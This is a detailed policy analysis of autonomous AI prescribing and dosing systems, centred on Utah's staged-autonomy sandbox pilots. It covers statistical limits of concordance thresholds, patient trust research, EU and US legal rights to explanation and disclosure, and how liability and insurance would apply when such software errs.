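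Nayak and colleagues tested a voice agent for adjusting long-acting insulin in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023). For eight weeks, 32 adults with type 2 diabetes either used the agent at home or had standard care. The agent asked about their glucose and insulin use, then told them how to change the dose under a protocol their clinician had chosen. Patients using the agent took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, compared with more than 56 days for those with standard care. At the end, 81 percent of the agent group had their glucose under control, compared with 25 percent of the standard-care group. The trial was small, and part of the benefit may have come from daily contact rather than better dosing decisions.

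These tasks are good candidates for automation because they have a measured target, quick feedback and limits on the dose:

| System | Target | Time until feedback | Limits on its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Glucose range | Minutes | Pump settings |
| Norepinephrine pump | Blood pressure | Minutes or less | Maximum infusion rate |
| Automated ventilator | Oxygen and carbon dioxide levels | Minutes or less | Ranges set by staff |
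| Voice agent for insulin | Morning glucose | About a day | Clinician's protocol |
| AI Clinician | Survival at 90 days | Up to 90 days | 25 dose combinations |
| Language-model agent for heart failure | Symptoms, test results and hospital admissions | Days to months | Whatever rules surround the model |

Quick feedback lets a system correct its mistakes. If a pump gives slightly too little norepinephrine, blood pressure falls and the next adjustment raises the dose. The AI Clinician receives new measurements every four hours, but none of them shows whether its last dose made survival more likely.

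### Language-model agents

A language-model agent that manages treatment has a broader job. It has to ask questions to find out what is wrong, decide which of several drugs to change, and recognize problems outside its task. Yet some of the best prospective evidence on language models concerns systems that advise clinicians. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to clinicians who worked with or without a language model that checked their decisions. Physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. Patients' reports of how they felt afterward did not differ significantly between the groups.

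Those results support an assistive system, in which a clinician decides whether to act on each warning, but they don't show how often the model would be right if its decisions took effect without a clinician's review. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the physicians' contribution made a large difference, although the AI was a sepsis treatment system rather than a conversational agent. The heart failure agents in the ADVOCATE program will need their own trials because neither result covers an agent that changes several drugs over months.

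Putting fixed rules around the language model, as Updoc is doing in that program, brings the task closer to the one Nayak and colleagues tested. The dosing rule can then be supported by its own evidence, and developers can test the conversation separately by comparing recordings with the values that reached the rule. This would reveal errors such as the software recording 150 when a patient says "one fifteen".

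A trial of the whole agent should also follow patients who stop answering it. Results from only the patients who keep answering would leave out those who became too ill, confused or frustrated to continue.

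## Widening autonomy in stages: the Utah prescribing pilots

Large trials take years, and companies already want to offer software that prescribes. Utah has chosen *staged release*, in which physicians first approve every prescription the software proposes, then check fewer as evidence accumulates. How well this protects patients depends on how much evidence each step requires.

### What the state can and cannot waive

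A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under supervision while the government sets aside some of the rules that would normally forbid it. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign any agreement to set aside rules. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice, or end it at any time for any reason.

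The state promises only not to take administrative action against the company and certain clinicians over specified rules, such as the one against practicing without a license. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of three recent agreements, the agreements leave federal law and the professional standard of care unchanged and do not shield anyone from liability.

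Utah also cannot waive the FDA's authority over medical devices. The FDA took no position on the first pilot when it became public, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. KSL reported in July that the company's executives would not tell a reporter whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA could still decide that such software needs its authorization.

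### The Doctronic pilot and the medical board's objection

Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the drug's label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, and renews the prescription or escalates the case.

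For the first 250 patients, a physician had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every renewal afterward. From then on, they would review 5 to 10 percent each month. The software is therefore assistive in the first phase and autonomous from the second. The agreement lists benchmarks for moving to the next phase, including concordance with physicians, but gives no number for any of them.

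On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. KSL reported that the board's chair, Alan Smith, also objected to the blood thinners on the list because they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

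The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot. They also invited the board to help review the data and future proposals. These safeguards are a good reason not to stop the first phase, but they don't address the risk in the second, when renewals no longer need a physician's prior approval.

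Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded part of the board's case. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The memo acknowledges that this missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth visit. One reason is that a requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults. Another is that Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills without the prescriber's authorization, although the memo admits that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person.

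The memo also relies on two safeguards that are weaker than they sound. The physician's approval ends with the first phase. The drug list supposedly excludes anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring, but the memo proposes requiring laboratory results for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for several drugs that prevent blood clots.

The state has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. It also changed the rule for leaving the first phase. Under the old rule, 250 cases could have covered all 190 drugs, little more than one case per drug. Now each group of drugs needs 250 renewals, plus the office's approval. This is an improvement, but how the drugs are grouped still matters. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinner apixaban. If the groups follow those classes, hundreds of aspirin renewals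 could qualify apixaban for autonomous renewal.

In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to fully automate them soon. The pilot's first term ran until October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilot will continue beyond its first term only if the office decides to extend it.

### Doctronic's first results

The state has published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

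| What the software did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87, finding the software too cautious |

The 87 needless escalations took up physicians' time. The 65 renewals are more worrying because, in the second phase, similar ones would reach the pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing information.

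The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, and that most disagreements carried mild risk. If so, 91 percent concordance on renewals may be close to the most any system could achieve, but it is still well below what the state requires of two newer pilots.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office's evidence of benefits was still limited to anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

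Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. The company instead had a study of 500 urgent-care cases. It reported that its treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2 percent of the time, but its main diagnosis matched in only 81 percent of cases. In at least 18 percent of cases, the treatment counted as a match even though the diagnosis did not. That can be reasonable if two illnesses need the same treatment, but the agreement rate depends heavily on how a match is defined.

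### Legion, August AI and Nolla

Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, mainly antidepressants, for stable patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to approve the first 250 requests before renewal and review the next 1,000 after it. Agreement between the physicians and the software must exceed 98 percent in the first stage and 99 percent in the second before review moves to monthly random samples. The software must immediately escalate any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects, is pregnant, or asks for a human. Patients must also have had no psychiatric hospitalization in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

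August AI, which the state announced on October 5, 2026, renews long-term drugs for stable adults. It checks for interactions, suicidality and gaps in treatment. Prescribers at first review its renewals before they are issued, then in later phases review them afterward. The company needs regulators' written approval before reducing oversight.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software writes first prescriptions. An adult with mild to moderate acne answers a questionnaire and photographs their face from five angles. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, and *hard stops* require it to turn away or escalate certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist, according to HealthDay (2026).

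The pilot has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Who reviews, and when | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two Utah-licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | At least 95% concordance, no missed hard stops, and the office's approval |
| 2 | Next 400 | The software sends the prescription, and physicians review every case afterward, once a week | The same |
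| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review at least 10% of cases each month, and immediately review any with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement | None; this is the last stage |

Every prescription carries a physician's name, but from stage 2 the patient may start using the cream before that physician has seen the prescription. In its general description of such pilots, the state mentions good results across "hundreds of cases" before the switch to retrospective review, but Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients.

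### What the thresholds can and cannot rule out

Nolla's software passes if physicians agree with at least 95 of its first 100 prescriptions. But a sample of 100 is small, so with a score of 95 the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. Software with a true rate of 93 percent would pass by luck about 29 percent of the time, while software with a true rate of 96 percent, close to what Nolla found in its internal tests, would fail about 21 percent of the time.

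The second condition may be even weaker than the first. Suppose that ten of the 100 patients have a reason for a hard stop and the software catches all ten. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If there are only two such patients, catching both is almost meaningless. The state should therefore count all the patients who needed a hard stop as well as those the software missed, and the company could add invented patients if there are too few.

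For rare harms, there is a convenient shortcut called the *rule of three*. If serious events happen at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

If none of Nolla's first 500 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 167. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious event.

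| Result | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| Physicians agree in 95 of 100 cases (Nolla's minimum) | True agreement anywhere from about 89% to 98% |
| Physicians agree in 246 of 250 cases (Legion's minimum) | True agreement anywhere from about 96% to 99.6% |
| Software catches all 10 hard stops | It misses up to 26% of them |
| No serious event in 500 patients | A rate of up to 0.6% |
| No serious event in 30,000 patients | A rate of up to 0.01% |

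These limits also assume that the company hears about every serious event. A patient who goes to another hospital may never tell it.

In the last stage, physicians see only a sample. If a month's prescriptions contain five errors and physicians review a random 10 percent, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

or 41 percent. With a 5 percent sample, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, the chance is 23 percent. If the software makes five errors every month, a 10 percent sample will take about six months to reach a 95 percent chance of including one. By then, about 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription, and the reviewer still has to recognize the error. Sampling can detect a common fault, but it is a poor way to find a rare and dangerous one.

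### Why concordance is not correctness

Physicians and software can agree and both be wrong. Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals from information the software had gathered, so they could easily share its mistakes, and automation bias can raise agreement further. The state could measure that bias by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's choice.

Easy cases also inflate concordance. Suppose 96 of every 100 applicants should get an acne cream. Software that prescribed it to everyone would reach 96 percent concordance even if the reviewers made no mistakes, but it would wrongly prescribe the cream to the other four. The hard-stop condition guards against this, but only for dangers that someone has listed.

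A company can also raise concordance by escalating more cases. If Doctronic's software had recommended only the 500 clearest renewals out of every 1,000 requests, physicians would probably have agreed with more than 91 percent of them, even though the software would have been no better at judging the other cases. The state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. It should also compare concordance and escalation rates to check whether a company approaching a threshold has started to escalate more.

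Disagreement does not prove that the software is wrong either. When two physicians review each case, as in Nolla's first stage, the state can compare how often they agree with each other with how often they agree with the software. But only the patient's outcome can show whether the prescription was good.

### From acne creams to blood thinners

Acne is a sensible place to start because the most likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually fade after treatment stops. Nolla also asks patients about their progress every week, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

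The same features make the results a poor guide to other drugs. A blood thinner can cause internal bleeding that nobody notices until it is severe, while stopping it can lead to a stroke. A clean record in 500 patients can't rule out a harm rate as high as 0.6 percent. Most people would accept that risk of a bad rash for a useful cream, but the same rate of fatal bleeding from mistaken renewals would mean six deaths in every 1,000 patients. The record might therefore justify autonomy for the cream but not for the blood thinner.

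The software also needs different capabilities for each task. Nolla's has to score photographs, whereas renewing apixaban safely depends on kidney results, other drugs and signs of bleeding. Evidence about the surrounding process could still carry over, such as whether identity checks work and whether escalated patients reach a physician quickly.

In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed much tighter limits for apixaban and two similar drugs. Before each renewal, the software would ask about bleeding, possible symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, interacting painkillers and recent or planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days, a physician would review the treatment twice a year after that, and current laboratory results would have to be on file.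 These rules would give the software much less autonomy over apixaban than over an allergy tablet, though both are on Doctronic's list.

### What a sound staged plan needs

In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that each increase in software's autonomy should require accumulated evidence. Even their highest level allows only limited action in defined uses, under continued supervision. That principle and the calculations above suggest five requirements for a plan like Utah's.

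The plan should specify the patients, drugs, sample sizes and thresholds before anyone sees results, and it should limit the number of attempts. Software with a true concordance of 93 percent has a 29 percent chance of passing Nolla's test in one try, but a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries. Legion and Nolla have numerical thresholds, while Doctronic's original agreement has none. The state says a company that misses a benchmark can't advance, but it should also specify when the company may try again.

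To track outcomes, someone should contact every patient after a set time, including those who stopped using the service, and compare their outcomes with those of similar patients who got prescriptions in the usual way. Nolla's weekly check-ins are a good start. Doctronic has to report harmful outcomes only if it becomes aware of them. The state has scheduled most measures of Doctronic's benefits for later phases, once it has more evidence of safety. Some of those measures, such as whether patients keep taking their drugs and stay well, would also be useful evidence about safety.

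**Independent evaluation.** Utah has learned from the dispute over Doctronic, whose own physicians review its renewals and whose outside evaluation began only after launch. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. For Nolla's type of pilot, the state also describes outside auditors who examine decision logs and test the safeguards. New proposals will get outside clinical and technical vetting before approval.

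**Retesting after updates.** Stanford professor Michelle Mello warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget reports. Under Doctronic's agreement, the software is expected to be updated regularly, with outcomes feeding into its training, but an update does not require a return to an earlier phase. If an update changes how the software makes decisions, safe results for 500 patients on the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The company could rerun a fixed set of old cases after every update and have physicians again approve the first new prescriptions. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, so it may already have such a set.

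Utah's rules for Nolla's type of pilot are strongest on when a system must move back a stage. Any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns the system to full physician review, and the company must report it within 24 hours. Doctronic's published agreement leaves the response to such events to the state's discretion.

A slow decline might never activate the 24-hour rule, so the plan also needs a numerical trigger. Suppose physicians review 50 of a month's 500 prescriptions, and the company moves back a stage if they disagree with six or more. If the true rate of disagreement is 5 percent, the trigger will cause a false alarm in about 4 percent of months. If the rate rises to 15 percent, the trigger will detect the increase in about 78 percent of months.

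Moving back also requires enough physicians to resume reviewing every case. A company that no longer employs them would have to stop prescribing, so its agreement should specify where patients will get their drugs in the meantime.

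## Informing patients and assigning responsibility for harm

A patient who renews a prescription through one of Utah's pilots may take the drug before any doctor has seen the request. She can judge that risk only if someone tells her about it. If the renewal harms her, she will also need to know who is responsible.

### What shapes patients' trust

People tend to prefer a human provider when everything else is equal. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which participants were less likely to use health care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. Longoni and colleagues traced this reluctance to *uniqueness neglect*, patients' worry that AI will overlook what is particular about their case. The reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision.

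Critics who reanalyzed the data found that participants clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew it outperformed the human. The original team agreed in its reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), that people weigh their dislike of AI against cost and performance and do not always reject it.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed the same written answers to four medical questions to 1,050 people of various nationalities, and then to 1,230 UK adults, changing only the stated author. Participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved, and those in the second experiment were also less willing to follow them. The effects were modest. In the first experiment, reliability and empathy ratings were no different when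 a doctor had supposedly worked with the AI.

That seems to conflict with the finding that people accept AI in a supporting role. One explanation is that "a doctor reviewed this" is a weaker assurance than "a doctor decided this." Reis and colleagues cite research in which people trusted the combination of humans and AI more once they knew humans would make the final decision.

In a larger experiment, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. Each person compared six pairs of visits, which differed at random in these features:

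| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data, rather than no information | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
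| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Performance mattered most, but patients rarely get performance figures. Certification by the local hospital mattered least, although a test on the hospital's own patients may be the most relevant evidence a patient could have. A hospital that has done such a test should explain what it found, because certification alone will not persuade many people.

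Patients may also care less about explanations than professionals assume. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, convened two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. The jurors chose among a system with a full explanation but below-expert accuracy, one with a partial explanation and expert accuracy, and one with no explanation and better-than-expert accuracy. Most chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes (86 percent) and for matching donated kidneys to patients (92 percent), but far fewer chose it for recruitment (25 percent) or criminal justice (22 percent).

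One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won." A patient who did not get the kidney might feel differently. In the scenarios, jurors also knew for certain that the unexplained system was more accurate, which a real patient would have to take on trust. The juries are good evidence that informed people will give up explanations for better results, but not that they would give up the means to challenge a decision.

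For *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. Seventy-two percent said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them about AI in their care, and 63 percent wanted more say over its use. Nearly half did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

In the same survey, 64 percent wanted to know if AI orders their prescription refills. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) words this question, answered by 1,737 people, as "Order prescription refills from a pharmacy," which sounds like paperwork. Diagnosis, where the figure was 81 percent, may be the better comparison for software that decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug.

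### Willingness in surveys and actual use

US adults have become less open to AI in their care, even as more of them regularly use it for health information. SSRS, a polling firm, found in January 2026 that 42 percent of 1,007 US adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. KFF (2026), a health research organization, reported in June that 29 percent of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17 percent two years earlier.

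People may treat a chatbot they choose differently from software their hospital chooses. But behavior also differed from stated attitudes within a single study. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About 19 percent did so when they thought a doctor had written them and 18.5 percent when they thought AI had, although they said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice. Participants could have saved the link out of curiosity, so this does not show that they would have taken a drug on the AI's recommendation.

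In its March poll of 1,343 adults, KFF found that 77 percent worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among people who had used AI for health, 41 percent had uploaded personal medical information, and most of those who had done so were worried about its privacy.

Patients' use of these tools doesn't prove that they trust them either. About one in five of these users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and about as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Someone who renews a prescription through software because the nearest clinic is full may not trust the software. The Utah pilots could provide more evidence about trust if they recorded how many patients leave after reading what the software does and how many ask for a doctor instead.

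Clinics that disclose their use of AI may lose some patients. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with 1,276 adults. Their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description of a physician did not mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI for administration and 3.15 when it mentioned AI for treatment. Clinics therefore have an incentive not to disclose AI use, which is a good reason not to leave disclosure to their discretion.

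### What to tell patients at each level of autonomy

A patient needs four facts, and the answers change with the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who checks it | What it cannot judge | How to reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician approves each decision | Suggests a treatment | The clinician, before anything happens | Anything missing from the record | Ask the treating clinician |
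| Software acts while a clinician watches | Changes the treatment itself | A named person who can stop it | Problems that its sensors do not measure | Call button, or a named nurse for the family |
| Software acts and a clinician reviews later | Makes the decision | A clinician, by a stated day, perhaps after the first dose | Anything missing from the record and the patient's answers | A number to call before the review |
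| Software acts without routine review | Makes the decision | Probably nobody, unless the software escalates the case | The same, with no later check to catch it | A number that someone answers at all hours |

The man with septic shock may be too ill to understand this, so staff would tell his family and explain it to him later. When treatment is planned, staff should tell the patient early enough for them to choose something else.

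Ankolekar (2026) argues in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that patients need to know what an AI system recommends, how certain that recommendation is in practical terms, where the system is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are, but seldom need a description of the algorithm. She sensibly proposes testing whether patients can answer questions on these four points afterward.

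A notice for an imaginary service that renews prescriptions autonomously might read:

> Software, not a doctor, will decide whether to renew your tablets. If it approves the renewal, the order goes straight to your pharmacy. A doctor checks about 1 in 10 renewals afterward, so a doctor probably won't check yours. The software uses your answers and a list of the drugs you have collected. It cannot examine you, and it does not have your blood test results unless you share them. If the software's result is uncertain, a doctor will decide by the end of the next day. **If you have chest pain, trouble breathing or fainting, call 911 now.** To have a doctor decide instead, or to question a decision, call [number] at any hour. This costs nothing extra. [Company] is responsible for the software's decisions.

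The company could show this notice to a few dozen patients and ask them whether a doctor will see their request before they get the tablets. If many say yes, the notice has failed, even if every sentence in it is true. Patients who ask for a doctor also have to be able to get one before their tablets run out, because otherwise they have not freely agreed to go without one.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

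In the European Union, patients' main protection against fully automated decisions comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorizes or that the person has explicitly consented to. Decisions based on health data must meet a stricter test, usually explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

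*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) applies Article 22 of the GDPR to medicine. An insulin system that sets doses by itself would fall under the article, but an assistive system might not, because a clinician makes the decision. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the competence and authority to change the outcome. The Court of Justice of the EU also read "decision" broadly in a 2023 case, treating a credit score as a decision because lenders nearly always followed it.

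By the same reasoning, a system might still fall under Article 22 if a doctor approves hundreds of its renewals without reading them. No court had settled this for medicine when van Kolfschooten wrote. Ankolekar points out that adding a human to protect patients can weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

Even when Article 22 applies, its remedies may come late. A patient can ask for a human to reconsider a prescription renewal, but she may already have taken the tablets. Van Kolfschooten adds that consent under the GDPR, unlike consent in health law, does not require access to an alternative treatment. She considers the long-established right to informed consent much stronger than the GDPR's disputed right to an explanation.

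The Court strengthened the second right a few months later. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled on February 27, 2025, that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

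If the software refused a patient's renewal, a counterfactual explanation that points to a missing kidney test might therefore be enough. The words "actually applied" also suggest that an unfaithful explanation would not satisfy the ruling, however fluent it was.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal.

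### Article 86 and medical devices

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, but that right does not cover most clinical AI. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask whoever used a high-risk system for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. Unlike Article 22, this covers decisions that a human made using the AI's output.

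The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, whereas AI in medical devices is normally classed as high-risk by a separate route. As van Kolfschooten notes, dosing software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86. Ankolekar's description of the Act as a legal basis for explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations is therefore too broad.

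Annex III includes emergency patient triage and the pricing of health insurance, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can also cover software that decides who is eligible for a public healthcare service, such as preventive screening. When the rules for Annex III start to apply in December 2027, Article 86 would entitle a patient to ask why triage software gave him low priority, but not why a device then gave him a particular dose.

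### Disclosure laws in US states

The United States has no general equivalent of these rights, and state laws focus on disclosure. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and hospitals to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, is broader, requiring providers to disclose any AI used in relation to a health service or treatment. They must do so by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

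Neither law entitles the patient to the reasons for a decision or to have a human make it instead. California's exemption also rests on the assumption that a reviewer will catch errors, which automation bias makes doubtful. A hospital that operates in several states could avoid much of the complexity by giving every patient the four facts in the table.

### One wrong prescription, three arrangements

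Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes spironolactone, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels when the kidneys work poorly. Her kidney function has worsened since her last prescription, but the test result is at another hospital. The software renews the drug for 90 days without asking for a recent test. She later collapses with a dangerous heart rhythm.

US malpractice law generally asks whether a professional took reasonable care and whether a failure to do so caused the harm. Product liability law asks whether a product was defective. Details vary by state, but the likely arguments are these:

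| | Clinician approves first | Clinician reviews the next Monday | No clinician reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Most exposed, for approving the drug without a recent kidney test | Exposed for harm after the review, if she missed the gap or failed to act | Probably not liable, unless she agreed to supervise or the prescription carries her name |
| Hospital or clinic | Answers for its employees, and perhaps for giving her too little time | Also answers for allowing a week's delay with this drug | Answers for choosing, setting up and monitoring the software |
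| Developer | Exposed if the screen hid the missing test | Exposed especially for harm before the review | The most obvious target |

In the second arrangement, responsibility depends on when the woman collapses. If she collapses on Friday, the review could not have saved her, so her case is mainly against whoever designed or chose the system. If she collapses two weeks after the review, the reviewer may share the blame. When one company builds the software, runs the service and employs the doctors, it may be liable in all three roles. Utah's agreements do not remove this liability.

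She must also show that the renewal caused the harm, although people with failing kidneys can develop high potassium without the drug. Courts often ask whether a cause was more likely than not. If *r₁* is the risk of such a collapse with the drug and *r₀* the risk without it, the share of collapses due to the drug is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose the risk of harm is 10 percent with the drug and 4 percent without it. The drug then accounts for 60 percent of the patient's risk, which favors her case. If the risk without the drug is 6 percent, that share falls to 40 percent and her case is much weaker, even though the software made the same mistake. Her own test results could change either risk, so the service needs to keep a full record of the data available to the software.

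Courts have not settled whether to compare autonomous software with a reasonable doctor or with other software, or whether software counts as a product in every state. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. A developer that never sought this approval does not have that protection.

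The EU's revised Product Liability Directive clarifies the law for developers by expressly treating software as a product. It is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts may presume some of what the patient must show when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

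### How malpractice insurance fits

Insurance determines whether there is money to pay a claim, not who is at fault. A doctor's malpractice policy normally covers her own professional services, but it may not cover a prescription that software issued in her name without her reviewing it. She should check with her insurer before agreeing to supervise such a system. Developers usually need product liability cover as well. Doctronic has said it holds a malpractice policy covering its AI.

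Insurance policies designed for doctors may suit software poorly, because one fault can harm many patients at once. For example, a policy might pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a faulty update injures 20 patients and each has a valid claim for $400,000, the claims total $8 million and the policy pays $3 million. The software company has to pay the other $5 million, and it may not have enough money to do so.

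A hospital should check the yearly limit on the company's insurance policy against the number of patients who could receive the same wrong decision before anyone notices. It should also check whether the policy excludes autonomous decisions and whether it covers claims made after the company closes.

### Should the makers of autonomous systems be liable?

In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability." Their example is the diabetic eye test that became the first autonomous system of its kind to get FDA authorization. Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, the company that sells the test, so in this case a developer is accepting liability rather than trying to shift it to doctors.

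The argument for holding developers liable is strongest for tasks that the user cannot check. The eye test does work that previously only ophthalmologists and optometrists did. A family doctor who orders it cannot correct its reading, so holding her liable for its mistakes would punish her without making anyone safer. The developer can improve the software, sees errors from many clinics and can include the cost of injuries in the price. A developer that refuses liability also gives buyers a reason to doubt the software's decisions.

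One objection is that courts, statutes and contracts assign liability, not definitions. A company could also escape this definition by calling its product assistive and requiring a doctor to click "approve." Liability should depend on what the doctor could realistically have checked, regardless of how the product is labeled.

Developers also do not control everything a hospital does. It might use the software on patients outside the operating domain, ignore an update or leave the escalation line unanswered. If the developer paid for the resulting harm, the hospital would have less reason to prevent it. A developer's promise to accept liability is also worth little if the company is small and lacks enough insurance.

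Treatment errors are harder to prove than missed diagnoses, because a patient can have a stroke even on the right dose of a blood thinner. A developer that paid for every bad outcome would also be paying for harm caused by the illness, and might refuse to cover the sickest patients. But if it paid only for proven errors, it would often avoid paying for harm its system had caused.

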